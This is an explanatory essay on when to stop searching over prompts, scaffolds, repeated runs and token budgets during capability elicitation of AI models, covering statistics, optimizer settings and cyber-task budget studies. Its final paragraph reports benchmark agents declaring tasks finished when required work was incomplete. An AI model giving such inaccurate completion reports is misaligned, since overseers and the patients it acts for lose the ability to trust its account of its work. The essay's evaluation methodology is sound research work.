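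Failure in one family can also raise the chance of success in the next, so a team can reasonably become more hopeful about its next step while becoming more pessimistic about the whole search. Suppose there is an 80% chance that exactly one of four families gives a big jump, with 20% for each family, and that a thorough search of the right one would find it. After the first family fails, the chance for the next rises from 20% to 25%, and after the second fails, to 33%. The chance that any remaining family works falls from 80% to 75% and then to 67%. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) describe this pattern in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* and call it psychologically counterintuitive.

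*Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) studies a researcher who chooses among many projects, of which at most one can succeed. It finds that if the search is worth starting, it is optimal to continue until the innovation is found, which may never happen. No patience rule, however long, would be right in that case. Elicitation teams can't simply adopt the same policy, because they have deadlines and several of their families may work.

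### Near-duplicate attempts

Attempts within a family can also be too similar to count separately. If a team writes two prompts and makes four trivial variants of each, it has ten attempts, but perhaps only two are independent. With p = 0.1, the chance that all ten fail would then be 0.9² = 81% instead of 0.9¹⁰ = 35%.

Most cases are less extreme. Suppose each attempt repeats the outcome of the previous one with probability r and is otherwise a fresh try. The chance of k failures in a row becomes

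(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − r) × p)^(k − 1)

For a run of 20 flat attempts, this gives:

| Chance r of repeating the last outcome | Chance of the run if p = 0.1 | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 61% | 55% |
| 0.95 | 82% | 88% |

Twenty flat attempts at r = 0.8 are weaker evidence than five independent ones. A team can't measure r directly, but it can count the different ideas it tried and use that number as k.

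If the team has a language model write its new prompts or scaffolds, the attempts may be more alike than they look. *PACEvolve* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly revise their own solutions, and describes a core failure in which they focus too heavily on local refinements, stop exploring and stagnate. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) examines repeated rewriting of a program by a language model. If the model tends to produce standard forms that were common in its training data, successive versions can drift towards them, which narrows the search even though nobody has restricted it.

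*LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) gives an example from the automated design of image-recognition networks. When a language model edited the file that describes the network, improvement soon stalled. Results were much better when the search represented the network's structure as a tree and transformed that instead, with the language model still doing much of the planning. Reducing the model's role in planning slowed progress at first but led to larger gains later. A team that judged this last method by its first few attempts would have dropped it.

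The record model also assumes that attempts are independent, which is false when they build on one another. *Records in Fractal Stochastic Processes* (2017) compares independent draws with a symmetric random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step up or down. Right after a record, the next step of the walk sets another with probability 1/2, however many steps came before. If a team makes each attempt by slightly changing the last one, its gains will tend to cluster in a similar way. A recent gain is then a good reason to continue, and a flat stretch does carry some information.

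### Smooth curves and staircases

Stopping at a plateau makes most sense when gains shrink gradually. Suppose each gain is a fixed fraction r of the one before. If the last gain was g points, all future gains together add up to

g × r / (1 − r)

If each gain is a fixed fraction r of the previous one and the last gain was 1 point, further search can add at most 1 more point in total when r = 0.5, and 4 points when r = 0.8. The recent slope then predicts the next gain, and a team that stops when the curve is nearly flat loses little.

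When the best score rises in steps, it might stay at 40% for thirty attempts and then jump to 70%. The slope just before the jump is zero, as it would be if 40% were the most the model could do. No calculation from the best-so-far scores before the jump can distinguish a temporary plateau from the model's limit.

Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Mitchell developed a theory of such staircases for genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, copy the better ones more often, and make small random changes (mutations) to the copies. The best score in the population often stays level for a long time and then rises suddenly, a pattern the three researchers call *epochal evolution*.

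*The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity* (Crutchfield and van Nimwegen, 1999) describes an evolutionary search over strings of 30 zeros and ones. Each string is divided into three blocks of ten and scores one point for every block that matches a target pattern. Of about a billion possible strings, some 3 million score 1, 3,069 score 2, and one scores 3. In a run with a population of 250 strings, the best score rose to 1 around generation 20, to 2 around generation 60, and to 3 around generation 170. At generation 160, the search had gone through a hundred flat generations, or 25,000 scored candidates, and was about ten generations away from the perfect string. A rule that let patience grow by extending the search to twice the generation of the last gain would have stopped this run at generation 40, before the second gain.

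During a flat stretch, the population keeps changing. Mutations alter the parts of a string that don't yet affect its score, so the population drifts through a large set of equally good strings, called a *subbasin* in the theory. Eventually one string undergoes a rare change, called a *portal*, that leads to a better subbasin. Better subbasins are generally much smaller, so portals get harder to find and the flat stretches tend to lengthen.

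Plateaus are commonly attributed to a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse, but van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1998) showed that finite populations also produce flat stretches without one. *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* analyses both causes. An elicitation team can sometimes distinguish them by looking at every score instead of only the best. If small changes to the best configuration nearly all lower the score, the team may have to change several things at once, such as asking for longer reasoning and raising the output limit to make room for it. If many variants tie with the best one, the search may be drifting, and the next useful change may depend on another change that has so far made no difference to the score.

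A related test problem, the Royal Staircase, resembles many agent tasks. *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search* (van Nimwegen and Crutchfield, 1998) divides each string into blocks and scores them in order from left to right, so a correct fourth block adds nothing to the score until the first three are correct. An agent may similarly have to find a file, run a program and submit the result in the correct format. Fixing the submission step won't raise its score while it still fails to find the file.

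With eight blocks of eight bits, each higher score is about 256 times rarer than the one below it. Over 500 runs, the algorithm took 530,000 evaluations on average to reach the top score, but some runs took fewer than 100,000 and others well over a million. So even someone who knew the average couldn't have told from a single flat run how close it was to the next rise.

The theory proves that a large gain can come soon after a run of flat scores, but it can't show how common this is in elicitation. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield built their test problem so that a route to a higher score always exists until the search reaches the top, but a language model may be unable to do a task. Elicitation teams also make dozens of attempts, not hundreds of thousands, and they can read transcripts to see what went wrong, whereas mutations are random.

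### Evidence from searches that use language models

Some newer searches have a language model propose each change to a program, which is closer to what an elicitation team does. *Relay, Don't Route* (2026) followed such searches over 100 generations, with a cheap model and a stronger one. The first 20 generations produced 76% of the total improvement with the cheap model and 79% with the stronger one. Progress came in jumps, with a median of only seven per run.

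Luck alone would produce some of this pattern, even though it looks like a search running out of improvements. In 100 independent draws from one distribution, an average of 4.2 draws after the first set a new record, and 2.6 of those fall within the first 20 draws. That is 62% of the records, with no change in the distribution. The comparison is rough because it counts records, while the 76% and 79% measure the size of improvements, and because these searches build on earlier programs instead of drawing independently.

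*LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026) reports an even steeper start, with most of the improvement in the first five of 100 iterations in every planning domain. The best program appeared at iteration 9 in one domain and at iteration 50 or later in all the others, including iterations 90 and 99 in two of them. A patience of 10 or 20 could easily have missed these later programs, but because most of the improvement came so early, the loss would have been less than half of the total gain.

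The shape of the curve also seems to depend on the model that proposes the changes. According to *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), good searches tend to make frequent small improvements, while evolutionary searches often make rare large ones followed by long plateaus. This is encouraging for teams that use a strong model to suggest attempts, because patience rules work best when gains are small and frequent.

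### When a plateau rule is sound

A plateau rule is a good way to decide when to leave a method family if the attempts in it were really different, earlier gains were frequent and gradually shrank, and the patience is long compared with the number of attempts before the last gain. Suppose a team has made 20 distinct flat attempts in such a family, where a gain is usually about 2 points. Under the constant-chance model, the next attempt has at most a 0.14 chance of a gain, so its expected gain is at most about 0.3 points. If an untried family offers an expected 6 points for similar effort, the team should switch.

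Ending the whole search requires some reason to think that the untried options resemble the ones that have failed. Malladi's *Searching in the Dark* reaches a similar conclusion with a model of a searcher who learns about unexplored items from those already found. She stops when the remaining items are too similar to what she has discovered, or when many of them are too dissimilar, which Malladi calls choice overload. An elicitation team with a long list of unfamiliar methods and two days of access left may reasonably stop for the second reason, but its flat scores are then no evidence that those methods would fail.

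## Setting a patience rule for a search over prompts and scaffolds

Before scoring the first attempt, a team has to decide what counts as an attempt, which score to watch, and how big a gain must be to count as an improvement (δ). It also has to set the patience (k), which is how many attempts in a row can pass without such a gain before the rule triggers, as well as a minimum number of attempts and a total budget, and decide what to do when the rule triggers. A team that makes these choices after seeing the scores can nearly always find a δ and a k that justify stopping where it already wanted to stop.

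### What to count and which score to watch

A change should count as an attempt only if someone had a reason to expect it to help. One workable convention is to write down that reason before each attempt and count attempts with the same reason as one. Trying five temperatures is then a single attempt, as is repairing a scaffold that crashed on a typo or a prompt whose correct answers the grader rejected because of their format. Without this convention, a team could use up a patience of 5 on crashes and learn nothing about the model.

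The score to watch is normally the one the final claim will be about, such as the share of tasks solved. But the best score of a single configuration can hide progress. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1 to 40 out of 100, and prompt B solves tasks 25 to 64. Both score 40%, so the rule counts B as an attempt with no improvement, even though B solves 24 tasks that A fails and someone who could use both prompts would solve 64.

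GEPA, a program in which a language model repeatedly rewrites prompts or other text and keeps the better versions, reports both the best single configuration's score and the share of tasks solved by at least one configuration. According to GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a large gap between the two means that the search has found different strategies for different tasks and has not yet merged them. Elicitation teams can use the gap as a hint about what to combine next. The gap is a poor stopping signal, because the combined figure also rises by luck as more configurations are tried. If every configuration has a 5% chance of solving some task, the chance that at least one of 20 will solve it is 64%.

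### How noise sets the minimum improvement

The minimum improvement δ has to be large enough that luck seldom produces it. Suppose a configuration solves 40% of tasks in the long run, and the team scores it once on 100 tasks. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the long-run one, is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 points. If the team scores an equally good configuration on 100 other tasks, both errors enter the comparison, and the standard error of the difference is √2 × 4.9 ≈ 6.9 points. The second configuration then has about a 24% chance of scoring at least 5 points higher than the first. With δ = 2, nearly four in ten equally good configurations would count as gains and reset the patience.

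Scoring both configurations on the same 100 tasks helps a great deal, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. This is called pairing. Only the tasks on which the two disagree then affect the comparison. If a is the share that only the new configuration solves, b the share that only the old one solves, and n the number of tasks, the gain is a − b and its standard error is

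√((a + b − (a − b)²) / n)

If the new configuration solves 10 tasks that the old one failed and fails 5 that the old one solved, the gain is 5 points with a standard error of 3.8 points. If two configurations scored 40% and 45% but their results were independent, they would disagree on about 49 tasks instead of 15, and the standard error would be about 7 points, the same as without pairing.

Even with only 3.8 points of noise, the team can't reliably identify a 5-point gain. To have an 80% chance of recognising such a gain and a 5% chance of mistaking luck for one, it would need about 365 tasks with pairing and about 1,200 without. The NAAIMES guide recommends this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, for choosing the number of test items.

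A team that can't get more tasks can run each configuration several times. Say a configuration always solves 30 of the 100 tasks, never solves 50, and solves each of the other 20 half the time. Its score averages 40%, and only the 20 uncertain tasks make it vary between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Averaging four runs halves this to 1.1, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.6. A δ of 3 is then nearly two standard errors, so an equally good configuration would score that much higher only about 3% of the time.

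Extra runs make the score on these 100 tasks more precise, but they don't show whether the configuration would do as well on other tasks. In its AI 800-3 report, NIST, the US standards institute, proposes statistical models that often quantify this kind of uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, and illustrates them with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks.

A reasonable δ is about two standard errors of the comparison the team actually makes or the smallest gain that would matter to the decision, whichever is larger. If a 2-point gain would matter and the standard error is 4 points, lowering δ to 2 only makes the team count more chance gains as improvements. The team has to measure more precisely or admit that it can't detect gains that small.

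### The lucky leader and the false plateau

Noise also inflates the best score in a search. Suppose a team tries ten configurations that each have a true solve rate of 40%, and each measured score has an independent standard error of 4.9 points. The highest of the ten scores will be on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 7.5 points, above the true rate. The top configuration will therefore score about 48% on average, even though it is no better than the other nine.

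The next configuration is a real improvement, with a long-run score of 45%. With δ = 2, its measured score must be at least 50% to count as a gain, and the chance of that is only about 18%. Five configurations this good would all fall short 36% of the time. A rule with a patience of 5 would then end the search, even though all five were real 5-point improvements.

The error of 4.9 points assumes that the random error in each attempt's score is independent, as it would be if each attempt used a new set of tasks. If all ten configurations share the same tasks, an easy set raises every score without changing the ranking. With the 20 uncertain tasks from the earlier example, the top configuration's score would still be about 3.4 points too high, enough to hide most of a 5-point gain.

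The remedy that takes the least compute is to re-measure the leader. The team runs the leading configuration again and uses only the new score, because luck in the old score helped make it the leader. Averaging the two scores would keep half of that luck. The runner-up also needs re-measuring, because the second-highest of ten scores is inflated too, by about 4.9 points in this example. Re-measuring the top three is sensible. If the leader's score falls, the team recalculates the best-so-far scores from the leader's original attempt onwards and checks whether the plateau still exists.

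Running every configuration several times reduces the effect of luck on its score, but four runs take four times as much compute as one. The team can save compute by running each new configuration once and repeating only those that score close to the leader. Neither method removes luck that comes from the choice of tasks. A prompt may happen to mention a trick that three of the tuning tasks need, in which case it will keep scoring well on them however often the team repeats the test, and only testing on new tasks can reveal this.

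Occasionally re-running the leader also catches changes in the model service. NAAIMES warns that providers may serve a model in a degraded state, for example because of compression or a configuration error, and that overall results may not reveal it. If this happened halfway through a search, every later attempt would look worse than the early leader, but a drop in the leader's own score on a re-run would reveal the problem.

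### Separate tasks and a complete log

The guide that NAAIMES published in July 2026 recommends that the exploratory, tuning and evaluation sets have no tasks in common, and that evaluators not look at the evaluation set during tuning. It suggests reserving 20–30% of the items for the final evaluation, which can make the final score very imprecise on a small benchmark. If the benchmark has 100 tasks and the true score is 40%, the standard error is 11 points with 20 evaluation tasks and 8.9 points with 30. However, each task that the team moves into the evaluation set makes the plateaus it observes less reliable.

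The log must record each change, its reason and its effect, along with the settings the team discarded and the rationale for the final configuration. NAAIMES also calls for evaluators to keep full transcripts, record the model version, provider and exact code version, and label each run as debugging, development or final testing. Without these labels, a reader can't separate debugging runs from real attempts, and so can't check the count that the patience rule relies on.

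The guide's section on elicitation sets no threshold for stopping. It doesn't recommend a patience value or minimum improvement, or require a minimum number of iterations. An outsider could see from the log when a team stopped, but the guide provides no standard for judging whether that was too early.

The NAAIMES guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation released for comment in January 2026. The draft uses the term "performance optimisation" for what NAAIMES calls capability elicitation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as covering both language models and agent systems, with a section on analysing and reporting results. The NAAIMES guide does not cover how to interpret results. For agents, it refers readers to the NIST draft and other documents, so an evaluator searching over scaffolds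 needs more than the NAAIMES guide.

The UK AI Security Institute instead defines completeness by coverage. Its protocol calls for a baseline and a pilot study, and its checklist includes exhausting the prompt techniques that could improve performance, such as chain of thought. A team can fail to meet this standard even if its scores have been flat for weeks. The institute's outline of the protocol does not specify a number of attempts, but a coverage list works well with a patience rule because it supplies the method families to try next.

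### Patience, minimum and budget

The right patience depends mostly on what happens when it runs out. If the team only moves to another method family, a patience of 2 to 4 distinct ideas is defensible, because the team can return later. If the search ends for good, patience should be much longer, since ten attempts without a gain are still compatible with a 26% chance of a gain on each attempt. Patience should also grow with the number of attempts before the last gain, or the search will probably stop too early after a late gain.

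The right patience also depends on how long each attempt takes. A patience of 50 may be practical when a program writes the prompts and each test takes a minute. If each scaffold takes an engineer a day, the same rule would mean ten working weeks without improvement before the search ends.

The *minimum number of attempts* keeps a search that starts slowly from ending too early. It is especially important with proportional patience, which would otherwise stop a search by attempt 4 if its only gain came at attempt 2. A number alone is a weak safeguard because a team can reach it by rewording prompts, so it is better to require at least one working attempt in each family on a list drawn up beforehand. An attempt is "working" if the tools run and the grader can read the answers.

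The *total budget* limits the resources the search can use if small gains keep resetting the patience. It should cover staff time as well as computation, and leave enough of both to re-measure the leading candidates and run the evaluation set. If the budget runs out while the score is still rising, the search has not reached a plateau, and the team should record the budget as its reason for stopping.

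### How automated optimizers stop

Programs that automatically search for better prompts or code have to put these choices into settings. GEPA's *Stop conditions* describes a NoImprovementStopper, which ends a run after a given number of iterations without a better score. The user has to add it and choose the number, which has no default. The documentation's examples use 30, 50 and 100.

The stopper has no setting for a minimum improvement. If it counts any rise as an improvement, one extra task solved by luck resets the patience count. It has a command for resetting the count by hand, which users should call only after validating an improvement externally.

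GEPA's documentation advises users always to set a maximum number of evaluator calls. DSPy, a framework for building programs from language-model calls, requires GEPA users to set exactly one of three budget options. One of GEPA's examples combines a patience of 50 iterations with a limit of 1,000 evaluator calls. If each iteration used more than 20 calls, the budget would run out before the patience rule could stop the search.

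GEPA ends a run as soon as any one of the user's stoppers triggers, unless the user requires all of them to trigger. If all must trigger, a search with a limit of 20 proposals and a patience of 5 continues until it has made at least 20 proposals and gone 5 iterations without a gain. Such a search also needs a separate hard limit in case the gains never stop.

With more than 200 items, GEPA recommends using 80% for training, where the language model studies the failures, and 20% for validation, where the program compares candidates. With fewer than 200, it usually recommends an equal split. In an elicitation experiment, both sets count as tuning data, because the winning candidate's validation score is the highest of many. The evaluator therefore needs a third set for the reported figure.

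OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving code with language models. A proposed revision of OpenEvolve's *CLAUDE.md*, a guide to the software for AI coding assistants, lists an early_stopping_patience setting, which it describes as "convergence detection", but gives no default value. By default, OpenEvolve divides candidate programs among five separate populations and moves programs between them only every 50 generations. The separate populations are meant to keep the search from settling too early on one kind of solution, but a short patience could end the run before they had exchanged any programs.

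OpenBox, a general tool for tuning settings, has a more elaborate rule. In one example, it tunes a classifier with a minimum of 10 iterations, a patience of 30 and a minimum improvement of 5% of the improvement made so far. The search had reduced the quantity it was minimising from 0.0333 to 0.0223, so the next step needed a predicted reduction of at least 0.00055. OpenBox predicted a reduction of 0.00052 from the best remaining candidate, so it stopped at iteration 41. A team writing scaffolds has no comparable way to predict the score of an unwritten scaffold, but it can still make δ a share of the gain so far.

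There is little evidence on which patience setting works best in these programs. Dria's *Iteration Impact Analysis*, a company's report on OpenEvolve, recommends stopping after 30 iterations without improvement and describes large gains after iteration 100. It deserves little weight because it gives two different figures for the best speed-up after 100 iterations, 34.1 times and 48.1 times.

GEPA's stoppers only control whether a run continues or ends. If the prompts stop improving, a person still has to decide whether to start another run with, say, a tool-using agent.

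### One log under three rules

Consider an invented search on 100 tuning tasks. The team runs every configuration four times and averages the results, so δ = 3 is nearly two standard errors, as in the earlier example. It could use any of these rules:

- **Fixed patience:** end the search when the last 4 attempts have raised the best-so-far score by less than 3 points.
- **Proportional patience:** if the last gain came at attempt m, end the search after attempt 2m. A score counts as a gain if it is at least 3 points above the last one that counted.
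- **Two-level rule:** leave a method family when the last 2 attempts in it have raised the family's own best score by less than 3 points. End the search when the last two completed families together have raised the overall best score by less than 3.

Neither the fixed nor the proportional rule can end the search before attempt 8. The team follows the two-level rule, and the last column shows when each rule acts.

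| Attempt | Method family | Score, % | Best in family | Best so far | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct-answer prompts | 24 | 24 | 24 | |
| 2 | Direct-answer prompts | 28 | 28 | 28 | |
| 3 | Direct-answer prompts | 27 | 28 | 28 | |
| 4 | Direct-answer prompts | 29 | 29 | 29 | Two-level: leave family |
| 5 | Reasoning prompts | 37 | 37 | 37 | |
| 6 | Reasoning prompts | 41 | 41 | 41 | |
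| 7 | Reasoning prompts | 40 | 41 | 41 | |
| 8 | Reasoning prompts | 42 | 42 | 42 | Two-level: leave family |
| 9 | Agent with tools | 31 | 31 | 42 | |
| 10 | Agent with tools | 39 | 39 | 42 | Fixed: end search |
| 11 | Agent with tools | 57 | 57 | 57 | |
| 12 | Agent with tools | 56 | 57 | 57 | |
| 13 | Agent with tools | 58 | 58 | 58 | Two-level: leave family |
| 14 | Agents that criticise each other | 55 | 55 | 58 | |
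| 15 | Agents that criticise each other | 57 | 57 | 58 | |
| 16 | Agents that criticise each other | 56 | 57 | 58 | Two-level: leave family |
| 17 | Agent that picks from several solutions | 53 | 53 | 58 | |
| 18 | Agent that picks from several solutions | 57 | 57 | 58 | |
| 19 | Agent that picks from several solutions | 56 | 57 | 58 | |
| 20 | Agent that picks from several solutions | 59 | 59 | 59 | Two-level: leave family and end search |

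The fixed rule ends the search at attempt 10 with a best score of 42%, because the last four attempts added only one point. The first two agents scored below the best reasoning prompt, as new scaffolds often do before someone fixes their faults. The search stops before trying the third agent, which would have scored 57%.

Under the proportional rule, the gain at attempt 6 allows the search to continue to attempt 12. The gain at attempt 11 then extends it to attempt 22, two attempts beyond the end of the log. The rule keeps the search going through the flat stretch, but the team still has to choose what to try. If the team had kept rewording its reasoning prompts from attempt 9 to attempt 12, it might well have stopped there with 42%.

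The two-level rule ends the search at attempt 20. Its inner part compares each new agent with earlier agents, so the rise from 31% to 39% counts as progress even though both scores are below the overall best. If the team had applied the inner patience to the overall best score, it would have abandoned agents after attempt 9, when that score had risen by only one point in two attempts.

The configurations from attempts 13 and 20 scored only one point apart, so the team should run both again on the tuning set before choosing one for the evaluation set.

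This comparison can't establish which rule is best, because the log is invented and a different one could favour the fixed rule. At 400 task runs per attempt, the two-level rule uses 8,000 runs, the fixed rule 4,000 and the proportional rule 8,800. If three attempts with tool-using agents and three with agents that criticise each other had all failed to raise the score, the two-level rule would have ended the search at attempt 14. The team would have had the same 42% that the fixed rule gave at attempt 10, and would have used 1,600 more task runs to learn that neither family helped.

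## Ending repeated runs and long agent runs

The team in that log ran every configuration four times, however clear the results were. It would have done better to stop early where the score was already precise and to make extra runs where it wasn't. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released optstop, an open-source tool that does this automatically. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes it in plain terms, and *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) gives the statistics and the tests.

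### Repeating runs until the score is precise

optstop tracks how uncertain a score is, regardless of whether the score is high or low. After each batch of runs, it calculates a *credible interval*, the range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability (97% by default), given the results so far and a starting assumption. If the interval runs from θ_L to θ_U, its width is

W = θ_U − θ_L

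The *precision rule* stops the runs when W falls below a target the evaluator sets in advance. A target of 0.05 means that the estimate has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way. If the runs were independent and all had the same success rate, reaching that target would take about 1,900 runs at a success rate of 50% but only about 360 at 5%, because results vary less when the rate is near 0% or 100%.

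optstop applies the rule at two levels. It can stop repeating a single task once the results for that task are clear, and it can end the whole evaluation once the average over tasks is clear. Some tasks then have two runs and others ten, so a plain average over runs would give too much weight to the tasks with the most runs. A *hierarchical model* avoids this. For pass/fail results, it gives each task i its own success rate θ_i, with

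log(θ_i / (1 − θ_i)) = μ + σ × z_i

Here μ reflects how well the model does on a typical task, σ is how much the tasks differ, and z_i is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The statistical model estimates all of these together. If a task's only run failed, its estimated success rate lies between zero and the average of the other tasks, and each further run moves the estimate towards the task's own observed success rate.

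When results vary a lot, the interval may narrow too slowly to reach the target within any reasonable budget. The *stabilisation rule* covers these cases. optstop fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops if the slope is close to zero, provided that it has at least four slope estimates and the slope isn't getting steeper. This plateau rule for uncertainty can stop too early, because the width shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs. The curve therefore always looks flat eventually, even though four times as many runs would still halve the width. An evaluator who stops on this rule should also report the width.

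Stopping early is riskiest when a model nearly always fails, because a string of failures quickly produces a narrow interval near zero. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of 0.05 is effectively 0.01. It also divides the slope threshold by five. For a single task, if every success rate is equally likely at the start, the interval's width falls below 0.05 after 68 failures in a row and below 0.01 after 348.

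Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three kinds of score (pass/fail, ratings from 0 to 10, and continuous scores) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks with ten runs per task. optstop ran in *shadow mode*, recording where it would have stopped while the evaluation continued to the end, so the shortened and full results came from the same runs. It would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs across all nine settings, and 59% to 84% in the pass/fail settings. On a scale from 0 to 100, stopping early would have changed the scores by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most.

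These savings are partly due to the large number of runs per task in the test, since an evaluation with three runs per task has much less to cut. When Pilditch compared the results task by task, three of the nine settings were inconclusive, though the pooled analysis found an average effect of early stopping very close to zero. The lowest success rate was about 5%, so the test never triggered the safeguard for rates below 1%, which Pilditch examined separately. In a simulation with pass/fail scores, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

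With continuous scores, optstop would have stopped after 54 to 142 runs, too few to cover all 200 tasks once. Missing some tasks makes little difference to an average, but it matters if the evaluator wants to know whether the model can do any of them. In that case, every task should get several runs before optstop can end the evaluation.

A precise estimate applies only to the configuration that produced it. Six of the nine settings used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the same writing benchmark. Pilditch varied the model's performance by limiting its output to 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). optstop would have stopped early at all three limits. An evaluator who had tried only the 50-token limit would have got a precise, low score for a model that did far better with more room to write. The saved runs are therefore best used to test other configurations.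 With the average 73% reduction in runs for pass/fail scores, a team could test nearly four configurations in the number of runs otherwise needed for one.

### What thirty failures leave open

Suppose a configuration fails a task 30 times in a row. The formula for flat attempts applies to repeated runs too, and gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate of

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

A model that has failed 30 times could still have a success rate of almost one in ten. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can run the model many times and check the results automatically.

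| True success rate | Chance of 30 failures in a row | Chance of at least one success in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 21% | 99% |
| 1% | 74% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 10% |

A model with a 1% success rate would probably pass the evaluator's test and then succeed at least once for an attacker who made 100 runs. The evaluator should base the number of test runs on how many runs an attacker could make. By the rule of three, it takes about 3N runs without a success to show that an attacker who makes N runs should expect less than one success, so an attacker who makes 100 runs calls for about 300 test runs.

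Spreading the 30 runs over 30 tasks gives the same bound on the average success rate, but a weaker bound for each task. The model might have a 50% success rate on one of the tasks, and there would still be an even chance that its single run failed.

More runs don't help if the configuration rules out success, for example when a task takes 20 million tokens and every run ends at 10 million.

### Budgets that end runs too early

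In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, published results from cybersecurity tasks with much larger budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one model response. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models continued to improve with the larger budgets, while older ones gained less. AISI cautions that these were all cybersecurity tasks and that the samples were too small for precise success rates.

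In AISI's runs, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. This kind of growth is easy to mistake for a plateau. If every doubling adds 3 points, going from 49 million to 50 million tokens adds less than 0.1. The curve looks flat there, even though doubling the budget again would add another 3 points.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, therefore measure growth relative to the size of the budget. If y is the score and cap is the largest budget tested, the remaining rate of growth is

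g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

They call the remaining growth weak if g is below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. This is a plateau rule with a minimum improvement of 0.3 points for the last doubling of tokens. They applied it to seven benchmarks and up to 12 models. Some of the data came from AISI's earlier cybersecurity work, such as the multi-step attack scenarios of Folkerts and colleagues.

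| Benchmark | Upper end of usual budget, tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain, points | Models still improving at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6 of 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | some |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | mostly newer ones |
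| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | some |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0 of 6 |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | – | 50 million | – | 10 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (a simulated cyberattack) | – | 100 million | – | 3 of 5 |

The TerminalBench score rose by 1.3 points with a budget increase of less than 40%. At that pace, a tenfold increase in the budget would add about 9 points, so the gain is not negligible. The FrontierMath figures are less certain because they rest on only twelve problems.

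On The Last Ones, two of the five models had levelled off by 100 million tokens, apparently for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview had completed most of the 32 steps. A flat curve can therefore come from a weak model or from a strong one with little left to gain.

AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If an agent fails a 20-hour task after one million tokens, the failure probably reflects the budget more than the agent's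 ability. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve have stopped getting harder as its budget grows.

Limits on the number of steps can have the same effect. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of tasks perfectly within 100 steps and 76.5% within 200, and its success rate was still rising. A limit that suits one model can be too low for another. *SynthDCB* (2026), which tests agents that operate devices, found that most of its five models had nearly levelled off by turn 20. Extending the limit to 50 turns added 0.13 points for each GPT model but 14.7 for Gemini.

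Larger budgets cost more, though AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit averaged only about $10 each. Irregular proposes choosing budgets by *cost per success*, which is the cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for most tasks, falls as successes appear, and rises again when most of the extra spending goes to runs that will never succeed. AISI suggests looking for the budget where it is lowest. That budget is sensible for estimating what a success costs, but capability can keep rising beyond it. Suppose 100 runs with a small budget cost $200 and produce 10 successes, while 100 runs with a larger budget cost $800 and produce 25. The cost per success rises from $20 to $32, but an evaluator who chose the smaller budget would miss 15 successes that an attacker could buy for $40 each.

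Longer runs don't always help. On HealthBench, all six models had levelled off within the usual budget. Yet McFadyen and colleagues raised the share of solved tasks from 50% to 78% by splitting the same total number of tokens among ten separate runs and counting a task as solved if any run scored above the median of all runs. In practice, someone would still have to pick out the best of the ten answers. On FrontierMath, the same change added less than 3 points, and the newest models sometimes did better with one long run.

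HealthBench runs almost never reached the 10-million-token limit. In over 99% of them, the agent submitted equivalent answers at least three times in a row, and the evaluation program then ended the run. The agents used few of the available tokens, so the flat curve is weak evidence of how they would have performed if they had used all 10 million.

### Runs that the agent ends

A larger budget doesn't help much if the agent stops before using it. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of medical patients, 1,053 runs ended with required work incomplete. The agent had declared itself finished in 744 of these (71%), and only 219 had reached the action limit. The agents' reports were unreliable, since 32% of the summaries that clearly claimed completion came from runs that had not achieved everything required.

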